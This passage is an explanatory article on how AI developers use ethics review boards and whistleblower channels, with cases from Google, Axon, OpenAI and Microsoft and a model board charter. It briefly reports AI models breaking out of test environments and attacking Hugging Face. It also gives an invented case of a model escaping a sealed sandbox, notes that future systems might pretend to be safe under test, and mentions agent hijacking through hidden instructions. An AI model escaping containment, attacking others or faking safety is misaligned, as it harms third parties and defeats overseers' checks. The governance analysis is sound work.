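# Ethics review boards and whistleblower channels in organisations that develop AI

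## What review boards and reporting channels do

Many organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use review boards and reporting channels to check their decisions about which projects to pursue, which models to release and how much risk to accept. A review board is a standing group, inside an organisation or attached to it, that examines AI projects for ethical and safety problems and advises or decides on them. A reporting channel is a defined route for staff to raise concerns outside their ordinary line of management, for example through a compliance officer or an anonymous web form. Both address the problem that the people who know most about a system's faults usually do not decide whether to release it.

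### What insiders see first

An AI model often goes through months of training and testing before anyone outside the company uses it. During that time, staff see the failed tests, the known faults and the arguments over whether they matter, but outsiders see little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of what outsiders learn about a developer's practices comes from the developer's own deliberate disclosures. These disclosures are thin. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about measures against them.

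Public disclosure also comes late. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour from the previous six months, so its staff may have known of some of this behaviour half a year before the public did. An organisation's own leaders can also learn of problems late. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led effort to build highly general AI, assumes that technical teams working directly with the models will know of a new danger before the project's leaders do.

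The managers who receive the bad news often have reasons to go ahead, as they may have promised a release date or a rival may have launched first. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, recall that Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in Business Standard, describes how two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and according to the employees the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that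 hosts AI models, and other organisations. The newspaper saw the messages, but its report does not establish whether better monitoring would have prevented the breakout.

The person who weighs a warning is often also responsible for meeting the launch date, which creates a conflict of interest. Executives in that position are not necessarily reckless if they go ahead, since some warnings are mistaken and delay has drawbacks.

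### Review boards and similar bodies

Ethics boards have very different powers. Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board loosely, as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Their examples include Microsoft's Aether committee, which advised the company's leadership on AI, and Meta's Oversight Board, which made binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

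A university's research ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the US) has the narrower job of protecting people who take part in research. A team that trains a language model on existing text and tests it in-house may have no research participants. The committee would then have little to examine, even if the model could help someone build a weapon. A company's review board can use the same case-by-case method for safety and ethics in general.

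The board of directors governs the whole company. It sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. Many directors work part-time and depend on management for their information, so Schuett and colleagues see the ethics board as a possible independent ally for directors. The ethics board works by persuasion, since it usually cannot force the directors to do anything.

A safety testing team runs tests, tries to provoke dangerous behaviour and writes up the results. A review board reads this evidence and asks whether it supports what the company wants to do. If the same people do both jobs, they assess their own work.

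In 2023, Schuett and colleagues called the decision to deploy a model "a decisive moment", because the company can still find faults and stop. That reasoning now looks incomplete. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, so a board that examined only releases would have reviewed them too late.

### Whistleblowing and the three levels of disclosure

The legal scholar Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a standard definition of whistleblowing by Marcia Miceli and Janet Near. Under this definition, a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. The practice need not be illegal and the recipient can be inside the organisation, so an engineer who tells the compliance office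 about a concealed fault is a whistleblower. For AI, it makes sense to include reports of danger as well, since a model may be hazardous even if nobody has done anything wrong.

A person can be a whistleblower without qualifying for any legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation, which means harm to a person at work because of a report.

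A report can stay within the organisation, go to a regulator or be made public. Internal reports go to a manager, a compliance office, a review board or the directors. Regulators are public authorities that can investigate or enforce the law. Public reports go to journalists, campaign groups or the world at large. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises European Union law for its staff there. They may report inside the company or to a competent authority, but the law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances. It protects staff if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time. It may also protect them if they reasonably believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that going to the authority would expose them to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence. The policy lets OpenAI staff in any country approach an authority without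 telling the company first.

In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept that staff should first raise concerns through an anonymous process that reaches the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, provided the company has set up such a process. Until it does, they argue, staff should remain free to go to the public.

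Many whistleblowers report internally before going outside. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, reports in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* that three-quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had first tried to deal with the matter internally. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, and more than 80% had gone outside by their last report. Neither sample includes concerns that a company heard and fixed, which rarely become public, so the true share that starts internally is probably higher.

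### How the two fit together

Review board members look at a decision before the company makes it, usually relying on papers from the project's own team. Even diligent members can miss a problem if the papers leave something out or the company never brings them the project. Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Executives may also go ahead despite the board's objections. In each case, someone on the staff is likely to know what happened and can report it through the whistleblower channel.

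The people who receive reports through the channel need to be able to judge a technical claim and change a decision. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* asks for a dissent channel that resolves concerns rather than only recording them. A review board could supply the judgment, and Schuett and colleagues suggest making it a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer whose research lead threatens dismissal over a safety flaw could then turn to the board, which could take the case to the directors or advise the engineer to find a lawyer. Schuett and colleagues find the idea promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". One difficulty is that board members who have just approved a release may have to hear a complaint that they approved it too soon.

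### An invented case: the omitted test

A hypothetical company is about to release a model that can write and run code. Its published safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In one of the twelve required tests, the model tries to get out of a sealed computer environment. It gets out in 9 of 40 runs, which counts as a failure. The release report sent to the review board omits this test and records a pass on the other eleven. The board does not notice the omission and approves the release, which is ten days away.

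The tester who ran the twelfth test reads the report and asks its author what happened. There could be an innocent explanation, such as that the problem was fixed and the test was passed on a rerun. The author replies that someone had set up the environment badly, so the result meant nothing, and that the launch manager agreed to drop it. This may well be true, but the board should have decided whether to disregard a failed test, and its members never knew that the question had come up.

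The tester asks the launch manager to send the result to the board, and when the manager refuses, she turns to the reporting channel. Her report gives the date of the test, the location of the logs, an earlier draft of the release report that includes the result, and the final version that omits it. She has to show only that the board decided without a result that the framework required, not that the model is dangerous. A compliance officer with no training in AI can check the omission in an afternoon.

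Much now depends on how the company classifies her report. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, an intentional violation of its AI safety policies is misconduct, and investigators gather documents and interview those involved. A worry about inadequate safeguards is an AI safety concern, which compliance staff review with experts to establish whether the right people are deciding on sufficient information. The policy specifies that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The tester's report fits both descriptions. If the company handles it purely as a safety concern, reviewers might not ask who removed the result. If it opens only a misconduct case, the inquiry may take longer than the ten days. OpenAI, for comparison, promises an update within 30 days of a misconduct report.

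Suppose the compliance officer does both, and tells the chair of the review board the same day. The board suspends its approval and asks for a rerun in a properly sealed environment. If the model stays inside, the release goes ahead a little late. If it gets out again, the board can stop the release or demand a repair. The board might also study the original result and approve the release anyway. The mechanisms have still worked in that case, even if the tester thinks the decision is wrong. Things go badly if the officer forwards the tester's message to the launch manager and does nothing else. The tester then has to consider going to a regulator and perhaps the press, and she will meet obstacles that an accountant reporting a forged invoice would not.

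### Why AI is harder than fraud

An AI tester who wants to report a danger may have no offence to name, whereas an accountant can point to a crime. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how American whistleblower law in finance grew out of scandals involving such crimes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the financial crisis of 2008. In AI, Bommasani and colleagues observed in June 2025 that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy, at clear risk, without breaking any existing law. California has since passed a law on frontier AI, but it protects people who warn of danger only if the potential harm is catastrophic.

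In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues judged it unclear whether US law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. The emails about poor monitoring, which came to light the following month, show that staff had in fact raised concerns, but only with their own executives.

The evidence is also harder to interpret than in a fraud case, where false accounts contradict a bank statement. If a model escapes in nine of forty test runs, the model might be dangerous or the test might be badly built, and competent colleagues can disagree about which. There is no agreed level of acceptable risk to measure the result against, and Schuett and colleagues add that future systems might only pretend to be safe under test. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing,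 and in 80% of cases it was a continuing practice. AI staff, by contrast, will often be warning of something that has not happened yet. OpenAI tells its employees that safety concerns can be matters of good-faith disagreement and that some will not be resolved to their satisfaction. That is fair, but it also gives managers a respectable way to dismiss concerns they would rather not hear.

The tester's logs show how a model got out of a sealed environment, so a newspaper that printed them could help others repeat the escape. The logs may also contain trade secrets. Katyal describes how companies use trade secrecy to shield their algorithms, and notes that even someone who obtains the code often cannot interpret it without running data through it. This makes it more important for insiders to speak up, but also more hazardous. An internal board has an advantage because staff can show its members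 everything, but a company that wants silence can use the same argument to keep reports internal. Hilton and colleagues agree that nobody should release confidential information needlessly, but they complain that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be failing to act.

Some AI staff give warnings as part of their job. An accountant who reports a fraud has plainly stepped outside the daily routine, whereas a safety tester delivers bad news every week. Lawyers call this kind of warning duty speech, and its legal status is a separate problem. In practice, employer and employee can describe the same conduct in opposite ways. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the reason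 was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public record does not settle who is right. The invented tester could face the same argument. Recording the failed test was her ordinary work, and her employer might say that reporting its disappearance was too.

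## Designing a review board: mandate, members and power to stop a project

In the hypothetical case of the omitted test, the review board could suspend its approval and ask for a rerun. Many real boards have no such power, and some hear about a project only if the company chooses to tell them. A board's founders settle most of this before its first meeting. Schuett and colleagues group the founders' decisions into five areas: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They recommend no single design, and they regard even a good board as an addition to a company's other safeguards.

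### What the board is responsible for

According to Schuett and colleagues, a board can advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help with risk assessments, review how the company manages risk overall, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers.

A review board has the widest reach when it advises the directors, because it can then address research priorities, military partnerships and the choice of investors, which shape a product long before anyone proposes to release it. Oversight of releases is narrower but easier to enforce, because each release has a date and needs a yes-or-no decision. A board can also write release rules in advance, such as a staged release rule under which a company first publishes a small version of a model and releases larger ones only if it sees no serious misuse.

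Board members who help with a risk assessment might add missing hazards to the list, try to get past a safety filter or hire outside testers. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may then check less thoroughly because they expect the board to catch what they miss. Members also become less independent, because they end up judging their own work. A general review of risk management adds little if the company already has internal auditors, and it takes more time and specialist knowledge than most part-time members have. The board's interpretation of the company's principles can matter a great deal if the principles are public and the interpretation is binding. A board at Google, for instance, could have found that an easily misused model broke the company's promise to "be socially beneficial".

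A small board that attempts all of this will probably do most of it badly. For a developer of advanced models, the best core mandate is to oversee risky projects, with access to the directors. The founding document should also specify who picks the cases, because managers who pick them can keep difficult projects away from the board. At Meta's Oversight Board, one of the board's own committees sets the selection criteria.

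### Inside or outside the company

An internal board consists of employees, who know whom to ask, can find documents and understand how the company works in practice. But senior management can disband the board at any time, and a member who opposes a profitable launch is opposing the people who set her salary.

An external board can be a separate legal entity or a group of outsiders under contract. Its members have less to fear from the company, and a contract can oblige the company to follow their decisions, which is very hard to arrange for an internal board. An external board could also serve several developers and build up experience. But outsiders get information more slowly, and few companies will agree to such a board because it takes power away from them.

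Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust. The trust funds a limited liability company, which contracts with the board's members. Meta therefore cannot simply stop paying a member whose decision it dislikes. However, Meta appoints the trustees, so the board is not fully separate from the company.

An external board can gain some of the advantages of an internal one by having its members sit in on project meetings or by inviting engineers to its own. Microsoft's Aether committee invites engineers to its meetings.

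### Who sits on it and who can remove them

The first members matter most, because they set the board's habits and often choose their successors. The directors can appoint them, or they can set up a formation committee that has time to vet candidates. Meta used a formation committee, and Schuett and colleagues generally favour this approach. They also think that a board is more independent if it fills its own later vacancies, since otherwise the company can gradually change the board's direction through new appointments. However, a board that chooses its own members may become a group of like-minded friends. Meta's board accepts suggestions for candidates from the public, which is a partial remedy.

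Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and members from different backgrounds are more likely to spot unfamiliar risks. Senior people are more likely to be listened to, which matters if the board can only advise, but they tend to have little time. The boards that Schuett and colleagues compared had between 8 and 22 members. Discussion is easier on a small board, but one member's conflict of interest has a greater effect.

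A company that can dismiss members at will can control the board without overruling it. Schuett and colleagues therefore want removal to require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and they would never allow removal because of how a member decided a case. Fixed terms also help. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can be reappointed twice. But if the company controls reappointment, a member near the end of a term has a reason to please it. A single longer term without reappointment removes that incentive.

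### Advisory, delaying and binding powers

An advisory board makes recommendations and the company decides. Executives readily accept such boards, and members may hear more candid accounts of a project because they cannot block it. If the board's advice is secret, however, the company can ignore it without consequence. Ignoring it becomes harder when the board publishes its advice, members resign, staff protest or shareholders apply pressure.

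A board with delaying power can hold a project for a fixed time or until the company meets a condition. A delay with no time limit is in practice a veto. In the invented case, a two-week delay might have been long enough to rerun the test. Delays harm the company most when a rival is about to launch.

A board has more power if its decisions are binding, but the company can still defy them. If the board is external, defying it breaches a contract, and the worst legal result is that the company has to pay. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no ethics board except Meta's that could bind its company, and Meta's board does not decide whether to build or release a product. Company law may also limit how much authority directors can hand over to a board.

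A contract can let the directors override the review board. Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring the same majority for an override as the review board reached in its decision. If a ten-member review board objected to a project by eight votes to two, at least 80% of the directors would have to vote to go ahead. With nine directors, that means at least eight votes.

Most developers will refuse to give a review board a full veto. A good second best is to let it pause a project until the directors have voted on whether to continue. The directors, who are legally responsible for the company, still decide, but they cannot later claim that they were unaware of the board's concerns.

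Voting rules can change a board's decisions. Suppose that seven members of a ten-member board attend a meeting. A decision takes six votes if it needs a majority of the whole board, but only four if it needs a majority of those present. Schuett and colleagues point out that high thresholds bias a board towards inaction. Inaction stops a project that needs the board's approval, but lets through one that can go ahead unless the board objects. Founders who care about safety should therefore require approval. They should also let members call urgent meetings, since a board that meets only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency that the company does not want to discuss.

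### Money, documents and access to the directors

Ethics boards' budgets have ranged from almost nothing to $20 million a year for Meta's board. Unpaid service is reasonable only when the duties are light. Paying members makes them somewhat dependent on the company, and the main concern is whether it can threaten to withhold the money. Meta reduces this risk by funding its board's trust several years in advance. Full-time members would understand the company better, but people with the right expertise usually have other jobs, and none of the external boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at seemed to require full-time work.

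A review board will find information harder to secure than money. A company can withhold a document, send it late or bury the important page in a long file, sometimes without meaning to. Board members need the right to request documents and to talk to staff without a manager present. They should also compare sources, because managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports too pessimistic.

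The review board needs to be able to report directly to the company's directors, ideally to a committee that deals with risk. Otherwise its objections have to pass through the executives in charge of the project in question.

### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members from fields including philosophy, economics, diplomacy and drone technology. They were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary. The announcement gave the council no power to stop or delay anything and did not explain how Google had chosen the members.

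One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Four days after the council was announced, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti said he had declined his invitation, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). On 1 April, a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

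The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, a member of Google's ATEAC council, regretted its loss. She writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) that the council was going to spend a whole day testing a facial recognition policy Google had drafted internally. Google had said it wanted people who knew things it did not, came from varied backgrounds and would criticise it bluntly but also listen. These are sensible criteria, and publishing them with the members' names might have helped. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that the discussion that followed might have been different if Google had given more context.

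A formation committee that consulted staff would probably have learned of the objections to James in advance. Google could then have chosen someone else or defended its choice with reasons. Instead, a dispute over one of its eight members ended the whole council, because the council had no procedure for settling such disputes and Google could dissolve it at any time.

The group might not have achieved much even if it had survived. Raicu doubted that a group meeting four times a year could change the course of research or products. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, argued that such a group needs the authority to refuse projects.

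### Axon's boards

Axon's ethics board lasted four years and changed what the company did, so its collapse is more instructive than the Google episode. The company, which makes tasers and police body cameras, set up the board in 2018 to give advice, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

Much of the design was good. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested later ones for the board to ratify. Each member received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon paid the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, $20,000 to prepare the agendas and do much of the staff work. Members had to keep quiet about products in development but could speak freely once a product was public. Axon also accepted operating principles, which were promises to the board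 about information and independence, and agreed to involve the board early. Even so, several civil rights advocates declined to join, partly because of the confidentiality agreements.

Axon's presentations took up so much of the board's first meetings that members had little time for discussion, and on one occasion they learned of a product only shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon responded by sending briefings and short videos in advance. In June 2019 the board concluded that facial recognition was too unreliable for police body cameras, and Axon held off adding it to its cameras. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board's influence also led Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

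Axon's ethics board studied taser drones for more than a year. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a trial would need and began a public report. On 2 June, after a gunman had killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, says in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required".

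Nine of the board's twelve members resigned on 6 June. Accounts that give the figure as nine out of eleven appear to use the board's size in 2019. The 8–4 vote implies that it had twelve members by 2022, and Fortune (2022) confirms this. Axon halted the project. Smith said it was unfortunate that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

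This board had information, outside staff, a public voice and, until then, a good relationship with the company, but it had no way to hold Axon to its promise of consultation. If the principles had required Axon's directors to vote before any announcement that went against the board's advice, Smith would at least have had to persuade the directors first. The strongest action the members could take was to resign, which they could do only once, and Axon was then free to design a replacement without them.

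It did so in September 2022, with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* describes the council as an independent body of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics who look at a limited number of early-stage products a year. The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the council and that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, though the 2019 report is still available from the Policing Project. The new council has published a report for 2023, and Axon expanded the next one into a general account of its responsible innovation work.

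Axon has since returned to both disputed technologies. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and told The Markup that it was still exploring taser drones, although it had none for sale. In November 2026 it made a $1.2 billion deal to sell Skydio's drones to police in the US and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*).

Facial recognition returned in December 2025 with a trial in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras that looked for some 7,000 people on police watch lists, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not see the matches, which staff analysed later. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argues that the technology has become much more accurate, and mentions "insights" from the new council without saying what they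 were. The old board had left open the possibility of changing its advice if accuracy improved greatly and became equal across races and other groups, so the trial does not in itself contradict that advice. But Axon acknowledges that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, and Friedman wants it to publish its evaluations. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Axon has met the old board's conditions.

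### What the large developers have now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is, at least on paper, the strongest of the current bodies. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board of directors. The company's leaders were to brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could, together with the full board, delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

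In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The committee now belongs to the foundation's board and oversees safety across both organisations. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases it finds unsafe. Not for Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, agrees that the committee can require safety measures and stop a release. The critics also note that the company must consider only its mission, not profit, in decisions about safety and security. They report that Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had delayed releases.

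The committee's independence is less certain, because at the time of the restructuring the foundation's and the company's boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition meant to reduce this overlap. Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he seems to be the second such director, but two people are a weak check if the rest of the foundation's board also runs the company. The committee's power to halt also concerns releases, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing.

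The committee's members are directors, so it is part of corporate governance, but it also does the work of a review board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is solely a corporate governance body. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, it gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the right to elect some of its directors, with the number due to rise to a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees influence who runs Anthropic, but they do not approve or refuse individual models. The power to stop a release lies with the executives and directors.

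Microsoft and Google DeepMind have had internal review bodies. Microsoft's advisory committee, Aether, had about 20 members when Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023. At DeepMind, the Institutional Review Committee appeared to be a group of employees who did this work alongside their main jobs. By 2025 Google DeepMind was describing a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by senior staff, that assessed projects against Google's AI principles. Internal bodies can know a project very well, but they are the easiest for a company to overrule or reorganise, and outsiders seldom learn when that happens.

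### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics think that better design would not fix the underlying problem. They accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using a show of ethical oversight to win trust without accepting any real limits. They argue that because a company sets up a board voluntarily, it will grant only powers that it finds acceptable. It will choose members whose names reassure customers and legislators, and consult them on matters where a refusal would do it little harm. The company benefits from the members' reputations when they agree with it, and it can overrule them or close the board when they don't. It can also tell legislators that oversight already exists and so delay a law that it could not abolish, which is why these critics consider a weak board worse than none.

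Several experts who commented on Google's council in MIT Technology Review made parts of this argument. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, said companies are comfortable with ethics as the daily work of finding and reducing harm, but "terrified" of judgments about whether a product line should exist. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any panel's recommendation overriding market demand. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, took a milder view, telling The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

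Defenders of boards reply that even an advisory board leaves a record and makes its advice harder to ignore. Axon offers some evidence for this. Because the departing members published their vote, everyone could see that Smith had announced a larger version of a plan his advisers had just rejected. Axon stopped the project, at least for a time, and a foundation that held its shares cited the failure to consult the board when proposing to end the work altogether. Axon also kept facial recognition off its cameras for six years, although Smith says police agencies wanted it. The board was not the only reason, since public opposition was pushing other technology companies to pause sales to police in the same period. The board's members also pressed for laws on licence plate readers and wanted legislators to regulate police technology more widely, so the board did not serve as an excuse to avoid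 legislation.

The reply is convincing only for boards that can speak in public. Google's council never met, so it gave no advice for the company to ignore. OpenAI's committee has far more power than Axon's board had, but the fact that it had delayed releases emerged only through testimony in a lawsuit. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's simple proposal that a board should make specific recommendations in public and the company should say whether it followed them and why. Calo's point still stands, because a board that a company creates by choice cannot replace a law that applies to all companies.

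### A model charter

The charter below is for a developer that will accept a delay but not an absolute veto. The numbers are starting points, and a small company could reduce most of them.

1. The board examines any project that could seriously harm people, including the training and internal testing of models as well as their release. The company gives it a full list of projects every month, and the board chooses which to examine.

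2. The company consults the board before it settles a design, and again before it releases the product, announces it or changes its intended use.

3. The board has nine members, of whom at least six have no other tie to the company. A formation committee that includes elected staff chooses the first members, publishes its criteria and tells candidates who else is under consideration. The board fills later vacancies from open nominations.

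4. Members serve one term of five years. Only a two-thirds vote of the other members can remove someone, and only for serious misconduct or inability to serve, never for an opinion or a vote.

5. The company pays fixed fees from a fund that it fills three years in advance. Members own no shares in the company or its competitors. The board hires its own staff and can pay for outside tests.

6. The board can see any document about a project within five working days and can speak to any employee in private. The company tells its staff in writing that answering the board's questions is part of their job.

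7. Six members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. Members with a conflict of interest leave the room. A project under examination needs a vote in favour, so a tie stops it.

8. If the board refuses approval, the project stops for 30 days. After that, only the directors can restart it, by a recorded two-thirds vote, once they have heard the board's chair without executives present.

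9. Any three members can call a meeting at 48 hours' notice. In an emergency the chair can suspend a project until the board meets.

10. The board publishes its recommendations within 90 days, leaving out only trade secrets and details that could help someone cause harm. The company replies in public within another 30 days and gives reasons if it has not followed them. The board keeps its reports on a website that the company does not control.

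11. Staff can bring concerns to a named member of the board. Nobody who voted to approve a project handles a complaint about it. Internal auditors check every year whether the company has kept to this charter.

12. The company can close the board or change this charter only by a vote of the directors and after a year's public notice. If three or more members resign within a month, every project before the board stops until the directors have published the members' reasons and answered them.

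## Running a review of an AI project

A board with the power to stop a project can still achieve little if it sees the project too late or receives a poor account of it. The procedure should therefore specify in advance which projects the board reviews, when it reviews them, what evidence it uses and how it follows up. Stanford University and Microsoft have both published figures on their review procedures.

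### When a review can still change the design

Reviewers have most influence before a team has collected its data or chosen what the system will optimise. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a panel that examines AI research proposals before the researchers receive their grants. One team proposed AI tutors that would try to keep students learning for as long as possible. The panel pointed out that such a tutor could score well by concentrating on students likely to stay anyway and neglecting those at risk of dropping out, who are often poor. The team had not built the system yet, so it could promise to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project. Another researcher told interviewers that the panel's comments concerned data the project had already collected, so it was too late to act on them.

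In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a check much later in the research process when it began asking authors to describe the wider effects of their finished work. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic data. At that stage authors could reword or withdraw a paper but could hardly redesign the research.

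A company that develops advanced models should review a risky project at least three times. The first review comes before the team settles the design and, for a large model, before training starts. The second comes before any test in which the model can run code or might reach the internet, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing. The third comes before anyone outside the company uses the system, even in a small trial. The later reviews can be short if little has changed.

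### Which projects to submit and how to sort them

The board should receive a list of every AI project, but most projects then need only a short form. The form's questions should be factual, such as whether the system affects anyone's access to work, housing or medical care, and whether it can send messages or spend money without a person's approval. The form should not include the question "Is this project high-risk?", because the team has an interest in the answer.

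*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme sorted grant proposals in stages. Applicants first filled in an ethics checklist. In one branch of the programme, the funder's own staff then looked at proposals that raised no immediate issue and decided whether they needed a full screening. Two or more independent experts did the screening, and serious or complex cases went on to a deeper assessment. The funder ran these checks only on proposals it was likely to fund, which saved work, and it never relied on the applicants' checklist alone.

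A company can sort AI projects into three review tracks by risk. Low-risk projects go ahead once a review officer has read the form. A single reviewer examines medium-risk projects within five working days, and high-risk projects go to the board. The officer should re-examine a random sample of low-risk projects every few months to check whether teams answer the form accurately. A project needs a new form if its model, data, users or purpose change.

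### Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar way of sorting projects, in which the answers to a small set of factual questions automatically determine which requirements a team must meet. Microsoft introduced quality checks on the results along with the questions. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through review between July 2025 and June 2026.

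Microsoft sends the riskiest uses of AI to a separate programme. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use", meaning one where the system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers.

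One of these cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings on a user's behalf. Reviewers and Microsoft's attack testers worried, among other things, that someone could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

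Another case was Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. The reviewers were concerned that users leave out important details. Someone who asks about a sore calf, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it.

These are sensible changes, but Microsoft does not make clear whether the reviewers prompted them or the product teams had already planned them. Microsoft has said that it declined to build and deploy some AI applications, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* noted in 2023, but its account of the programme does not include how many projects were refused, delayed or approved with conditions. Outsiders can see that the programme is active, but without these numbers they cannot tell how often it changes a decision.

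### What the team hands in and who reads it

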